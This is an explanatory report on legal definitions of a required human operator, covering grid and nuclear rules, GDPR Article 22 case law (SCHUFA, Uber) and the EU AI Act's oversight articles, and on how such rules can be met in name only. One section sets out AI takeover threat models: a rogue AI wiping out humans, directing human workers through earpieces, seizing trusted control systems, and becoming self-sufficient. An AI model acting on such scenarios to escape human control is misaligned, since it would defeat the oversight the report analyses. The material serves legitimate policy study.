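# Who counts as a human operator in law, and how the requirement can be met in name only

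## What is a required human operator, and how can the requirement be met in name only?

A required human operator is a person who must, by law, be involved in running a machine or making a decision. These rules cover nuclear reactors, electricity grids and, in the European Union, AI systems that the law classes as high-risk. A person who satisfies such a rule is a qualifying human operator. The rules matter most in critical infrastructure, meaning systems such as power, water, gas and transport whose failure would seriously harm the public. Each law has its own list of these systems.

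A company can obey a rule that requires a human operator and still let software make the decisions. It can pay someone to approve whatever the software proposes, seat the operator in another country, or send a worker to turn whichever valve the software selects. Whether any of this is lawful depends on how the rule describes the human, and lawmakers have written these descriptions for different purposes.

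Safety is the most familiar purpose of requiring a human operator. The North American Electric Reliability Corporation (NERC), which writes reliability standards for the grid, told its federal regulator that its personnel rules exist to keep "suitably trained and qualified personnel" in positions that can affect the grid's operation. A California bill, SB 833, extended the idea to AI. The version that passed the state Senate 36–0 called for a human who could monitor the AI in real time and approve any action it proposed before it took effect, according to *Senate Approves McNerney's Bill to Ensure Human Oversight of AI*, a press release from the office of the bill's author, Sen. Jerry McNerney.

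Other rules require an operator so that someone is accountable for the result. Under NERC's *Operating Personnel Credentials*, a person without a certificate may do reliability work in a control room only under a certified operator's direct supervision, and that operator "has ultimate responsibility" for the work. *Exploring Moral Exercises for Human Oversight of AI systems* (2025) similarly says that humans should oversee AI so that people stay in control of these systems and accountable for them.

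A human operator may also be required in order to protect jobs. John Schulman, a co-founder of OpenAI, said in the talk *Keeping Humans in the Loop* that New York's subways still have conductors because the conductors' union lobbied for them. He meant this as a warning, since every occupation could lobby for the same protection and much of the benefit of AI would then be lost. The example also shows that a rule meant to protect jobs is met as long as the person is paid. If the purpose is accountability, a name on the log may be enough. Only the safety purpose plainly requires the person to examine anything.

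### The argument from dependence

A newer reason for requiring humans is that an AI system cannot easily act against people if it needs their willing work to keep power, water and transport running. The journalist Timothy B. Lee made this argument in *The AI safety debate is focusing on the wrong threats*, a May 2023 essay in his newsletter Understanding AI. Lee thought much of the worry about an AI takeover skipped a step between superior intelligence and superior power. Controlling the world takes workers, infrastructure and raw materials, and a rogue AI would start with none of them. If it designed a virus that killed everyone, nobody would be left to replace failed servers or repair power lines, so the internet would stop, and the AI would stop with it. Robots could not take over this work, because few had the dexterity and all needed people to repair them.

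Lee called the resulting policy "physicalism", meaning that humans should stay firmly in control of the physical world. He wanted caution about self-driving cars, humanoid robots and military drones. He also passed on a recommendation from Matthew Middelsteadt, a cybersecurity expert at the Mercatus Center, that safety-critical systems run on a separate network controlled by workers on site. The essay's most useful evidence is a 2015 attack on Ukraine's power grid. Hackers with suspected ties to Russia cut off power to about 200,000 Ukrainians, and utility workers restored it within a few hours by bypassing the computers. They could do that because they knew the equipment and could operate it without the software. However, this is a single incident, and the attackers were human.

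In her newsletter Planned Obsolescence, Ajeya Cotra of the AI evaluator METR proposed in January 2026 a measurable point at which AIs would no longer depend on humans. She defined a self-sufficient AI population as a set of AI systems, with their chips, robots and power supply, that could keep copying itself indefinitely if every human died. AIs that wiped out humanity before reaching that point would destroy themselves too. According to a summary in The Sociable, a report from the research organisation RAND likewise lists surviving "without human maintainers" among four things an AI would need to cause human extinction.

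AIs' self-sufficiency depends on deployment as well as ability. If people keep building and maintaining power plants, AIs that could in principle do the work may still lack the robots to do it when the people are gone. A law requiring human operators would affect deployment, but Cotra doubts that regulation will delay automation within the AI industry by more than a couple of years once the capabilities exist. She thinks a self-sufficient AI population is more likely than not within ten years. Lee, debating her in *How Long Until AI Doesn't Need Humans?*, a 2026 interview, gave it less than a 10 per cent chance within twenty.

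*Human-AI Mutualism Is Unstable under Capability Asymmetry* (Mohseni, 2026) uses a bargaining model to work out how far an AI's dependence on people protects them. People and an AI divide one unit of resources. θ is the fraction of its output that the AI could still produce without human cooperation, so it depends on people entirely at θ = 0 and not at all at θ = 1. An AI that cares nothing for people will give up at most the share 1 − θ, because their cooperation is worth no more than that to it. If x is the share that leaves people as well off as they were before AI, a bargain can give them that much only while θ < 1 − x. If AI makes resources five times as productive in human hands, x is one fifth by Mohseni's formula, and the protection ends, at the latest, when the AI can produce 80 per cent of its output alone. Even before then, an AI with enough bargaining power may leave people worse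 off than they were before AI.

A second result in the model bears more directly on drafting laws. If the AI can get the same input from several interchangeable groups, each group gets only what it would have had with no deal. The AI's dependence therefore protects suppliers only if nobody can undercut them. If a utility can replace an operator with a more compliant one overseas, the operator is in a poor position to refuse. Mohseni assumes rather than derives that θ rises as AI becomes more capable. On that assumption, human leverage gives people more time for alignment, which means making an AI's goals fit human interests, but cannot replace it.

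The argument applies to more than takeover. Governments have also depended on people's cooperation, and *Gradual Disempowerment* (2025) argues that this is much of why they respond to their citizens. Even a totalitarian state needs people to staff its security apparatus.

The most serious objection comes from *Takeover Not Required*, a single-author essay from the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), which argues that people will willingly give AI control of infrastructure because it is profitable. The essay imagines two investment firms with equally good trading software. One employs a team to understand each recommendation before acting on it, while the other follows the software blindly, makes many more trades and earns far more. A legal requirement partly answers the objection because it binds both firms, but each still has an incentive to look for the cheapest person who satisfies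 the wording of the law.

Labour shortages add to this pressure. Fortune (2026) reported that the US energy sector needs 500,000 more workers by 2030 and that humanoid robots may have to fill part of the gap. Once an organisation relies on an AI-run process, its right to switch the process off may be of little use. *How Could AI Eliminate Humanity?* (2026) describes an organisation that keeps legal authority and physical access but still finds it hard to intervene because it has no workable alternative. Organisations can avoid this outcome with fallback systems, retained expertise and rehearsed transitions, which make it easier to stop the process.

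The argument also has a gap, because needing human bodies is different from needing human judgment. Cotra and Lee discussed an AI that directs people through cameras and earpieces. Lee thought a society run that way could be possible a decade or more before robots can do everything people do, though he hoped people would not put up with it. They disagreed about how many people it would take, with Cotra asking about a thousand and Lee thinking tens of millions. The number matters because if a few thousand people were enough, an AI could coerce or recruit them. A reader commenting on Lee's 2023 essay at Understanding AI argued that a rogue AI would only need to control the systems that people trust and take direction from, and would not need an army of loyal human accomplices. The reader wrote that warehouse staff already pick and pack items at a machine's direction and would not notice if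 a rogue AI took the machine over. Those staff would then be AI-directed workers, meaning people who perform physical tasks that an AI system has chosen and specified.

### By act, by status or by function

The shortest kind of definition identifies the human operator by an act. The US Atomic Energy Act, as reproduced by PocketLaw, defines an operator as "any individual who manipulates the controls of a utilization or production facility", which includes nuclear reactors. The federal regulation, as reproduced by FindLaw, defines controls as the apparatus whose manipulation directly affects a reactor's reactivity or power level. The Act's definition sets no conditions on what the individual understands, where they are or who gave the instruction, although the licensing rules built on it add other conditions.

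A law can instead define an operator by status, such as holding a licence. For the electric grid, a NERC reliability standard, which is not a statute, requires control centres to fill their real-time operating positions with people who have earned and kept a valid certificate. Alberta has its own version, AESO's *Operating Personnel Credentials*, which takes effect in July 2029 at the earliest. Status does not always require an individual application. Under US nuclear regulation, a generally licensed reactor operator holds a licence as a member of a class.

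A definition by function identifies the operator by what the person is able to do. Article 14 of the EU AI Act, in the text on the European Commission's *Article 14* page, requires high-risk systems that "can be effectively overseen by natural persons" while in use. The Act calls this human oversight, meaning that people can understand, monitor, override and stop the system. It divides the work between the provider, which develops the system or places it on the market, and the deployer, which uses it. European data protection law also looks to function, but for a different purpose. Article 22 of the General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR) concerns decisions based solely on automated processing, and the test for whether a person has taken part is meaningful human involvement. *Constitutive vs. Corrective* (2026) distinguishes Article 22, which calls for a human to take part in making the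 decision, from Article 14, which calls for one who is ready to step in but may leave most decisions alone.

An inspector can easily check acts and licences by reading the control log or looking up a certificate. Function is much harder to check, as *Doctrine as a Fixed Point* (2026) notes of Article 14, which requires a human who is able to override the system but does not require one to be present. A regulator cannot easily observe an ability that nobody has had to use. *On the Complexities of Testing for Compliance with Human Oversight Requirements* (2025) expects regulators to choose somewhere between a checklist and a trial, in which overseers watch a system for a set period and testers record whether the overseers catch its errors.

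Rules often combine different kinds of requirement. The regulation on FindLaw counts someone as actively performing an operator's functions only if they fill a shift position that requires a licence and carry out its duties.

### One control room, five arrangements

Picture the control room of a regional electricity grid. An AI system reads measurements from the substations, forecasts demand and works out which circuit breakers to open and which power stations should raise their output. The utility could staff the room in any of these ways:

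- **A.** A certified operator on site studies the AI system's proposals, decides and sends the commands.
- **B.** A certified operator on site approves every proposal within seconds. This is rubber-stamp approval: the operator has the formal power to refuse but does not in practice examine what comes up.
- **C.** A certified operator in another country watches thirty sites at once. This person is a remote operator, someone who controls or supervises equipment from elsewhere, with a supervision ratio of one to thirty.
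- **D.** A local technician opens and closes switches when the AI system says so.
- **E.** Nobody is there, because the law accepts the software as the operator.

Suppose the law used only one of the three definitions, with "controls" broadened to include the grid's switches. Going by the wording alone, each arrangement would fare as follows.

| Arrangement | By act | By status | By function |
|---|---|---|---|
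| A | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| B | Yes, if the approval key sends the command | Yes | Yes on paper: the operator can refuse |
| C | Only when the operator sends a command | Yes, if the certificate counts abroad | Yes on paper: the operator has a screen and a stop button |
| D | Yes: the technician works the switch | Only if the technician holds a certificate | No: the technician neither decides nor oversees |
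| E | No | No | No |

The functional "yes" for B is open to dispute. *Constitutive vs. Corrective* says that clicking "approve" on every decision without real judgment does not make someone an overseer. Schulman's *Keeping Humans in the Loop* set a higher bar. Before a consequential action, the AI would have to make sure that the human understood the reasons for it and its costs and benefits, perhaps with a quiz. An operator can fall into B without acting in bad faith. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* notes that some decisions happen too fast for a human to check, and that people in the loop tend to trust the system too much. This automation bias can lead them to accept its output even when other evidence shows it is wrong.

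For C, the answer depends largely on what the distant person is said to be doing. Companies that run automated vehicles distinguish the remote operator from the remote assistant, who gives the vehicle information or advice but, they say, does not drive it. The number of machines per operator also matters. Another reader of Lee's essay proposed on Understanding AI that only on-site operators should control repair robots, with each controlling up to ten. A third replied that such a rule would need worldwide enforcement, and that an inspector cannot easily tell whether a robot has a wireless link to the internet.

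D fits the definition by act surprisingly well because the technician's hand is on the switch, whereas an experienced controller who telephones the same instruction to a substation touches nothing. A superseded 2005 grid standard, NERC's *Operating Personnel Training*, applied to positions with primary responsibility for real-time operation "either directly or through communications with others". Under that wording, the controller counts as an operator, but the technician does not necessarily count as one. If an AI system gives the instruction instead of the controller, no person holds the responsible position.

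E fails under every definition because each one requires a human being, whether described as an "individual", a certificate holder or "natural persons". It becomes lawful only if a legislature drops the requirement or redefines "operator" to include software. A utility that wants most of E's savings without a change in the law would have to try B, C or D.

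## When does the GDPR treat a decision as made by a human?

The GDPR, the European Union's main privacy law, restricts decisions about people that software makes by itself. The restriction doesn't apply when a person makes the decision, so a company has a reason to put someone at the end of an automated process and call the result human. Regulators and courts have dealt with this practice since the law began to apply in May 2018. Their answers are probably the most developed body of law on rubber-stamp approval, although none of it was written for power stations.

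### The words of Article 22

Article 22 gives a person the right not to be subject to "a decision based solely on automated processing, including profiling", if the decision has legal effects for them or "similarly significantly affects" them. Profiling is the automated use of personal data to evaluate someone, for example to predict whether they will repay a loan.

Neither the regulators nor the courts have accepted a literal reading of "solely", under which one keystroke by an employee would make the decision partly human and take it outside the article.

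The GDPR does not define "decision". Recital 71, in the explanatory preamble, says a decision may include a "measure". Its examples are the automatic refusal of an online credit application and online recruitment without any human intervention.

A legal effect is a change in someone's rights or legal status. The regulators' guidelines list a cancelled contract, a refused housing benefit and denied entry at a border as examples. Their examples of "similarly significant" effects concern access to credit, health care, jobs and education. Under the guidelines, the effect of targeted advertising usually isn't significant enough to count, but it can be if the advertising exploits people's known vulnerabilities.

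Even a decision that meets all these conditions may be lawful. Article 22 allows full automation if the decision is necessary for a contract with the person, if EU or national law authorises it, or if the person has explicitly consented. A company that relies on a contract or consent must let the person obtain human intervention, express their point of view and contest the result. A law that authorises such decisions must contain suitable safeguards. Decisions based on sensitive data, such as health or ethnicity, are subject to tighter limits.

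A human can therefore be involved either before the decision or after it. If someone takes a real part before the decision, Article 22 does not apply. If nobody does, and the contract or consent exception applies, a human must be available afterwards to anyone who asks. Later involvement works fairly well for a refused loan, because the bank can still grant it, but it would be of little use to a hospital that had already lost power.

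The guidelines treat Article 22 as a general prohibition, even though it is worded as a "right not to be subject", and the EU's Court of Justice took the same view in 2023. A company can therefore be in breach even if nobody has complained.

### More than a token gesture

The Article 29 Working Party, a group of national data protection authorities, adopted the final version of the guidelines (WP251rev.01) in February 2018. Its successor, the European Data Protection Board (EDPB), endorsed them. The guidelines are not binding, but most later discussion starts from their test for meaningful human involvement.

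Under the Article 29 Working Party's guidelines on automated decision-making, a company cannot avoid Article 22 by "fabricating human involvement". If an employee routinely applies automatically generated profiles to people and has no actual influence on the result, the decision is still solely automated. Human oversight must be more than a "token gesture", and the person doing it needs the authority and competence to change the decision. That person should also consider all the relevant data. The company should record in its data protection impact assessment how far humans are involved and at what stage.

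A company can satisfy some parts of this test on paper more easily than others. A job description can confer authority, and certificates can document the training that competence requires. But no document drawn up in advance can prove that an operator considers the relevant data, because the operator must do so in each case. In the control room described earlier, the certified operator who approves every proposal within seconds has the authority and probably the competence, but fails the requirement to consider the data.

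The guidelines also give an example of a decision that does count as human, in which software produces what is in effect a recommendation and a person reviews it and takes account of other factors before deciding. The other factors matter because someone who sees only the software's output, and perhaps the data it used, has little basis for disagreeing with it. A grid operator who can also telephone a repair crew has more.

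### A credit score that was already the decision

In case C-634/21, decided on 7 December 2023, the Court of Justice ruled on who makes the decision when one company's software produces a score and another company acts on it. SCHUFA, a German credit information agency, uses personal data to calculate the probability that someone will meet future payment commitments, and passes this score to banks and other businesses.

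A lender refused a loan to an applicant, identified in the judgment as OQ, after SCHUFA supplied negative information. OQ asked SCHUFA what data it held and wanted some of it erased. SCHUFA disclosed the score and described its method in general terms, but withheld the factors and their weights as trade secrets. It also argued that it only supplied information and that its business partners made the decisions. Hesse's data protection commissioner rejected OQ's complaint, and the administrative court in Wiesbaden referred the matter to the Court of Justice of the European Union.

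The Court of Justice held that calculating the score was itself an automated decision if the third party that receives it "draws strongly" on it to make, carry out or end a contract. The Court relied on the Wiesbaden court's finding that banks refuse consumers' loan applications in almost all cases where the score is insufficient.

The Court's main reason was that SCHUFA's argument would leave a gap in the law. Only the bank would have taken a decision, but only the agency could explain it, so OQ could not get a useful answer from either. To prevent this, the Court read "decision" broadly enough to include a calculation that had previously seemed only preparatory.

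The bank's staff mattered little to the Court's reasoning, though somebody at the bank may well have had the formal power to lend despite a bad score. The Court did not ask what that person knew or how long they spent on the file, because it could see from the pattern of results that the score settled most cases.

In SCHUFA, one company passed the score to another, so the ruling left open how its reasoning applies when the software and the human are in the same organisation. Austria's Supreme Administrative Court faced that situation later the same month. The country's public employment service had built a system that grouped jobseekers by their predicted chances of finding work, and it maintained that its counsellors had the final say. The court cited the SCHUFA ruling, held that the counsellors' final say did not settle the matter, and sent the case back for findings on how strongly their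 decisions depended on the system's grouping.

However, a pattern of results may not show whether a reviewer was careful. If software is right 99 times in 100, careful and careless reviewers will both agree with it about 99 times in 100. The Court did not have to distinguish between them because it was concerned with whether OQ could get an explanation. A rule meant to make humans catch errors would have to, and would need evidence about the reviewer as well as the outcomes to do so.

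### Uber's fraud reviewers

The Amsterdam Court of Appeal looked for that kind of evidence in a judgment of 4 April 2023 about drivers whose accounts Uber had deactivated for alleged fraud. The drivers said that software had dismissed them. They asked how it had done so, which the GDPR entitles people to know when a decision falls under Article 22.

According to Uber, its software flagged possible fraud, a specialist risk team in Kraków investigated under internal protocols, and deactivation required two members of the team to agree. In March 2021 the Amsterdam District Court had accepted this account and found that the decisions were not solely automated.

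The Court of Appeal disagreed and held that Uber had not shown that human involvement was much more than symbolic. Uber had not made clear the reviewers' qualifications and level of knowledge, and nobody had spoken to the drivers before closing their accounts. The court ordered Uber to give drivers information about the basis of the decisions.

The two courts heard much the same description of the process, but the appeal court expected Uber to prove more. The lower court took a protocol requiring two reviewers as good evidence of human decision-making, whereas the appeal court wanted to know who the reviewers were and what they had done in the cases at hand. The judgment shows that a company can lose because it cannot demonstrate that its staff did more than rubber-stamp decisions, although it does not establish that Uber's staff rubber-stamped any. This standard is much easier for a regulator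 to work with than one that requires proof of rubber-stamping.

The result also did not depend on where the reviewers worked. A team in Poland was deciding about drivers in other countries, but the court's objections would have applied equally to a team in the same place as the drivers. Article 22 does not support a ban on remote operators as such.

In a companion judgment issued the same day, the court treated Uber's automated matching of drivers to rides as a decision with significant effects, because it influences what drivers earn. By the same reasoning, a utility that lets software allocate jobs to its technicians could be making automated decisions about them, even though their work on the equipment is not a decision about anyone.

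### The British version

The United Kingdom kept the GDPR after leaving the EU, but the Data (Use and Access) Act 2025 replaced Article 22 with four new articles, 22A to 22D. Article 22A puts the regulators' test into statute by providing that a decision is based solely on automated processing if there is "no meaningful human involvement" in taking it.

The Act does not define "meaningful", but it requires anyone applying the test to consider, among other things, how far the decision is reached by profiling. This is consistent with the SCHUFA ruling, since a person who mostly adopts a profile contributes less to the decision. Article 22D lets ministers make regulations declaring that particular kinds of case do, or do not, have meaningful human involvement. Ministers could use this power to close loopholes as soon as they appear, or to declare minimal review sufficient.

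The UK has put the definition of a human decision on a firmer legal footing, but it now requires a human decision less often. Under the EU text, a decision made without real human involvement is unlawful unless an exception applies. Under the UK text, most such decisions are allowed, as long as the organisation tells the person about the decision and lets them make representations, obtain human intervention and contest it. The UK keeps the stricter approach mainly for decisions that use sensitive data.

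The UK regulator, the Information Commissioner's Office, gives the most useful detail on what a reviewer must do in its guidance on AI and data protection, which predates the Act. Under this guidance, reviewers should weigh and interpret a recommendation, consider all the available input data and take other factors into account. The two main reasons it gives for review losing its meaning are automation bias and systems whose outputs people cannot interpret.

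Under the guidance, decisions may also count as solely automated if reviewers routinely agree with the system and cannot show that they have genuinely assessed its outputs. Agreement alone is not a failure, but the organisation then needs other evidence that the reviewers checked the outputs. A log of what they opened and for how long would be a start, though experiments would have to test how well such evidence reflects real checking.

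### The attempt to rewrite Article 22

The EU's text may change too. In November 2025 the European Commission proposed the Digital Omnibus, a package of amendments to the EU's digital laws. The Commission's draft of Article 22 appears in the Council of the EU's *Presidency compromise text on Omnibus VII* (2026). It dropped the "right not to be subject" and said instead that a significant decision "may be based solely on automated processing" under the existing conditions of contract, law and consent.

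The larger change was to the contract exception. WP251rev.01 says that automation is not "necessary" for a contract if an effective and less intrusive way of reaching the same goal exists, so a company that could reasonably use human decision-makers would struggle to rely on the exception. The Commission's draft would have let the company rely on it even if a human could take the decision. The accompanying recital called for the least intrusive option, but only among equally effective automated ones.

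EDRi's *Beyond Simplification*, a position paper from a network of European digital rights groups, objected that this turned a prohibition with exceptions into a permission with conditions. It warned that automated decisions could become the default in employment and credit, with human intervention reduced to a formality. The draft left the right to human intervention in Article 22 untouched, so the objection is about how that right would work in practice. If far more decisions are automated, the people who handle requests for review may have less time for each. An easier route to lawful automation would also weaken the incentive to fake human involvement, because companies would have less need of a token reviewer.

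The EU's data protection authorities were also unconvinced. According to a summary by the law firm Addleshaw Goddard, the EDPB and the European Data Protection Supervisor, who oversees the EU's own institutions, said in a joint opinion that the law should keep the prohibition in principle. But they wanted it to be clearer when automation is necessary for a contract.

The Council of the EU, which represents the member states, has since changed its position more than once:

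- **February 2026.** The Council's presidency circulated a compromise that removed the Article 22 amendment altogether. EDRi's *Assessment of the first draft* (2026) welcomed the deletion, which left the existing article and its right intact.
- **April 2026.** An amendment came back. As the Council of the EU's *Omnibus VII (Digital Omnibus)* (2026) explains, the second compromise kept the structure of a prohibition with limited exemptions. Its recital, however, revived the Commission's point about contracts, so that automation could be "necessary" even where it was not the only way to take the decision.
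- **May 2026.** A third text from the Council of the EU restated the individual's right in the recital and again included the looser reading of "necessary".
- **June 2026.** The Council had expected to agree its position at the end of the month, but took the item off the agenda after eight member states led by Germany asked for more time, according to AAVIT's *Digital Omnibus* (2026), a notice from a Czech industry association.

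Member states agreed their negotiating position on the Digital Omnibus on 21 October 2026, according to the Council of the EU's *Digital rulebook* (2026). Germany, Austria and Estonia voted against it, Tomas Rudl reported in *Mehr KI-Training, weniger Datenschutz* (netzpolitik.org, 2026). The disputes that drew attention were about matters other than Article 22, chiefly cookies and the use of personal data to train AI. Lexie White's account of the position, *EU member states finalize Digital Omnibus negotiating stance*, does not mention Article 22, and the spring drafts are the best available guide to what the Council wants there.

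None of this is law yet, and the 2018 wording applies until the institutions agree on a final text. They can negotiate one only after the European Parliament settles its own position, which is expected in February 2027, according to Rudl's article. The outcome is hard to predict because the privacy organisation noyb, in its *Ranking*, counted more than 1,000 amendments to the privacy parts of the package.

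The Commission's draft and the Council's compromises mostly concern when a company may make decisions without a human. The Commission kept the word "solely", so it would still matter whether a given reviewer's role counts as human involvement. The SCHUFA and Uber rulings would therefore remain relevant even if the contract exception became much wider.

### Breakers and valves

Article 22 would nevertheless do almost nothing to keep a human in charge of a power grid, because it protects individuals from decisions about them and sits in a law that covers only personal data. It applies when an electricity supplier's software cuts off a household for not paying its bills, since the software has used data about particular people to make a decision that significantly affects them. Grid software might instead open a breaker because a line is overheating, cutting power to the same household and 5,000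 others. Article 22 would not normally apply, despite the wider effect, because the readings came from a substation and the decision was about a line.

A legislature could not fix this just by extending Article 22 to machinery. Two of its three exceptions, consent and contract, depend on a relationship with one identifiable person. Its safeguards work only if that person learns of a decision and can challenge it in time to matter. A breaker that opens wrongly can do its damage within seconds, so an infrastructure rule has to involve a human before the act or give someone the means to stop it in progress.

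The reasoning about sham involvement does carry over. A rule for grid operators could adopt WP251rev.01's requirement that the person has the authority and competence to change the decision and considers all the relevant data. It could also require access to information that did not come through the AI system, the engineering equivalent of the guidelines' "other factors". This would exclude an operator who approves everything without reading it. It would also exclude a technician who only works the switch that the software has selected, because the technician has no more influence over the decision than the employee who routinely applies automatic profiles.

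SCHUFA can help drafters decide which step to regulate. If a utility's control-room staff almost always follow a forecasting tool's recommendation, that recommendation is in effect the decision, whatever the operating manual calls it. A rule could require the utility to treat a system's output as a decision once staff draw strongly on it, and to show what the humans add.

The Uber judgment suggests that the utility should have to prove that its operator thought about a proposal before approving it. An inspector who arrives after an incident will find it hard to show that an operator was not thinking, so it is more practical to make the utility keep evidence of who reviewed a proposal, what training they had, what they looked at and whether they had time to refuse. A utility that could produce only a protocol and a list of approvals would then be in the same position as Uber.

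The borrowed test still has a serious weakness. Judges developed it by looking back through the files of a few disputed decisions, but a grid operator may handle hundreds of proposals in a shift. No court has said how many decisions one person can review before the review stops being meaningful, and a remote operator with thirty sites could claim to satisfy every part of the test at each of them. An infrastructure rule would have to set its own supervision ratio and minimum review time, because the case law provides neither.

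## What does the EU AI Act require of the person who oversees an AI system?

The EU AI Act comes closer to regulating power grids than the GDPR does. It sorts AI systems by intended use, and its high-risk uses include some in the supply of electricity, gas and water. If the control room described earlier were in Germany or Spain, the Act might determine what its operator has to be able to do.

The two most important articles are Article 14, which covers the design of a high-risk system and binds the provider, and Article 26, which covers its use and binds the deployer. The deployer here would be the utility. Neither article applies to infrastructure until 2 December 2027.

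### What the provider has to build

Article 14 first requires that people can effectively oversee the system while it is in use, and this expressly includes the design of the interface. Its second paragraph gives the purpose of oversight, which is to prevent or minimise risks to health, safety or fundamental rights, including risks from reasonably foreseeable misuse. It is arguably easy to foresee that some operators will stop reading the proposals after the first few hundred, so a provider may not be able to design only for attentive operators.

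Under the third paragraph, the safeguards must match the system's risks, its level of autonomy and the context of its use. The provider can build a safeguard into the system, specify one for the deployer to put in place, or do both. A company selling grid software could make the software hold every switching command until an operator confirms it. Or it could let the software act without confirmation and state in the manual that the utility must keep two operators on shift. The second option costs the provider less but works only if the utility follows the manual.

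The fourth paragraph comes closest to a description of the overseer. The provider must supply the system in a form that enables the people assigned to oversight, "as appropriate and proportionate", to do five things:

- understand what the system can and cannot do, and monitor it well enough to detect and deal with anomalies and unexpected performance
- remain aware of automation bias
- interpret the output correctly
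- decide not to use the system in a particular situation, or disregard, override or reverse its output
- intervene in its operation, or bring it to a halt in a safe state with a stop button or something similar.

Statutes rarely name automation bias. The Act does, but the overseer only has to be able to "remain aware" of it, and a warning on the screen or an hour of training might be enough for that. An overseer can know about the bias without resisting it, and nothing in the paragraph requires the provider to show that overseers catch errors.

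The stop button is also less simple for a power grid than for most software. Job applications can wait if the program that sorts them stops, but electricity keeps flowing when grid software stops, and somebody has to balance supply and demand without it. A safe halt therefore depends on staff who can still run the network by hand, as the Ukrainian utility workers did in 2015, though Article 14 does not mention such staff.

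Only the fifth paragraph requires humans to approve a particular output before anyone acts on it. It applies to remote biometric identification, such as picking out a face in a crowd. The deployer may not act on a match until at least two people with the necessary competence, training and authority have separately verified and confirmed it. The rule does not apply in law enforcement, migration, border control or asylum if EU or national law treats the double check as disproportionate.

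The paragraph shows that the drafters knew how to require a real check by a set number of people, because they required one for face recognition, though not for power grids. Judging by the European Commission's consolidated text of July 2026, this year's amendments to the Act did not change any part of the article.

### Does anyone have to watch?

Article 14 requires that people be able to oversee the system. The duty to have someone oversee it comes mainly from Article 26. Its second paragraph, reproduced on the European Commission's *Article 26* page, requires deployers to assign oversight to people with the "necessary competence, training and authority" and to give them the necessary support.

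Article 26 sets conditions for who the overseer is, but hardly any for what the overseer does with a given proposal. For example, it does not say that the overseer should consider all the relevant data, whereas the data protection guidelines do. The Act does not define "support", though it might be read to include enough time and enough colleagues.

Even the training requirement is hard to define. In *EU AI Act shines light on human oversight needs*, Andrews quotes Johannes Walter, a researcher at the ZEW economic research institute in Germany, who gave the example of judges. He said they are highly trained in their own work, but there is little research on how to make them better at handling advice from an AI. Certified grid operators may be in much the same position.

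In *Human oversight of AI systems*, published by In Principle, Krzysztof Wojdyło, a lawyer at the Polish firm Wardyński & Partners, pointed out a larger gap: no provision expressly orders deployers to exercise oversight. Read literally, Article 26(2) only settles who should oversee a system if anyone does. Article 26(3) preserves the deployer's freedom to organise its own resources, which a utility could cite to justify having no oversight. Wojdyło called the omission "an essential defect" and drafted a provision that would require deployers to ensure that people effectively oversee high-risk systems for as long as the systems are in use.

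He still thinks the duty exists. The Act's preamble presents human oversight as necessary for safety, which makes little sense if a deployer can decline to provide it. The instructions for use must also describe the oversight measures, and Article 26(1) obliges deployers to follow those instructions. Finally, some deployers must describe their oversight in a fundamental rights impact assessment, so he argues that the drafters must have assumed there would be oversight to describe.

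A court would probably agree with him, because the literal reading would make Article 14 almost pointless. For infrastructure, though, the duty he infers requires little. According to a summary by the law firm Taylor Wessing, the impact assessment does not cover the infrastructure category, so a grid operator would not have to write the description he relies on. It would mostly just have to follow the manual. If the manual calls for someone to look at a dashboard once a shift, the grid operator can comply by having someone do that.

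Article 26 imposes some plainer duties on deployers. They must monitor how the system is working, suspend its use if they have reason to think it presents a risk even when used as instructed, and keep its automatic logs for at least six months. If the logs record when each proposal appeared and when the operator approved it, an inspector could see that the approvals took two seconds each. Uber could not produce this kind of evidence in Amsterdam, although here it might count against the deployer.

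### Which infrastructure systems are covered?

These requirements apply only to high-risk systems. For infrastructure, point 2 of Annex III, the Act's list of high-risk uses, covers only AI systems that serve as "safety components" in managing and operating critical digital infrastructure, road traffic, or the supply of water, gas, heating or electricity. The list does not include railways or aviation, though AI inside regulated products such as rail systems can be high-risk separately under Annex I.

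Under the Act's original definition, a system could qualify as a safety component either by performing a safety function or because its failure could endanger people or property, as the law firm Jones Day explains in *Draft EU Guidelines Clarify When AI Systems Are High-Risk* (2026). The EU has since amended the definition in the Digital Omnibus on AI, *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026). This law is already in force and is separate from the Digital Omnibus that would rewrite Article 22 of the GDPR. According to its preamble, a system has a safety function if the provider intends it to prevent or reduce dangers to people's health and safety or to property. Systems meant solely for purposes such as performance optimisation, service efficiency or automation do not count.

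A provider therefore has much influence over whether Article 14 applies to its product. Disclaiming high-risk uses in the small print is not enough, because the European Commission also looks at the advertising and technical documents. But a company that consistently describes its grid software as an efficiency tool can reasonably argue that the software is not a safety component.

In its *Draft Commission guidelines on the classification of high-risk AI systems* of 19 May 2026, the European Commission says that a safety component of infrastructure must directly protect the infrastructure's physical integrity. The component might detect a dangerous condition or a worn part, prevent or limit harm, reduce its consequences, or supervise another system that does one of these things. Jones Day observes that this seems to exclude systems that have no protective function but could create a hazard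 by malfunctioning. The Commission interprets the term more broadly for regulated products, where it includes such systems.

The draft narrows the category in three other ways. It excludes systems used solely for cybersecurity, so an AI that only defends a grid against hackers does not need an Article 14 overseer under this category. It also excludes AI safety components in nuclear energy production, because the EU directive that defines critical infrastructure leaves nuclear-specific equipment to other laws, although the electrical parts of a nuclear plant could be covered. Finally, the user must be an organisation its government has formally identified as a critical entity. McCann FitzGerald's *Critical Infrastructure Spotlight* (2026) concludes that the same AI system is therefore high-risk at a utility with this designation but not at one without it.

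It is unclear whether the software in the imaginary control room would count as high-risk. The Commission gives demand forecasting as an example of something that would not be high-risk by itself. Deciding which power stations should raise their output looks like optimisation, but opening a breaker before a line overheats looks like a safety function, because it prevents physical damage. The provider could not avoid the rules by splitting the software into modules, because the Commission would assess linked components together if they jointly serve a high-risk purpose. However, the draft takes account of whether a backup system could prevent the harm, so a utility with separate protective equipment on its lines might argue that the AI is not what keeps them safe.

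### How an operator can keep a system out of the category

The Commission's general position is that a system whose intended purpose is on the high-risk list remains high-risk even if a human is added. The Act requires human oversight of high-risk systems, so it would be circular if promising oversight were enough to escape that requirement.

The Act has an exemption for systems that do only minor work within a listed use, such as sorting files before an assessment. Human involvement can help a provider show that the work is minor, but the European Commission says that a provider cannot get the exemption "simply by adding" a requirement for it. Software that produces a specific recommendation or evaluation of a case is too influential to count as preparatory, even if a person makes the final decision. The EU's Court of Justice took a similar view of SCHUFA's credit scores. Where the exemption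 depends on "proper human review", the review must be meaningful and comprehensive.

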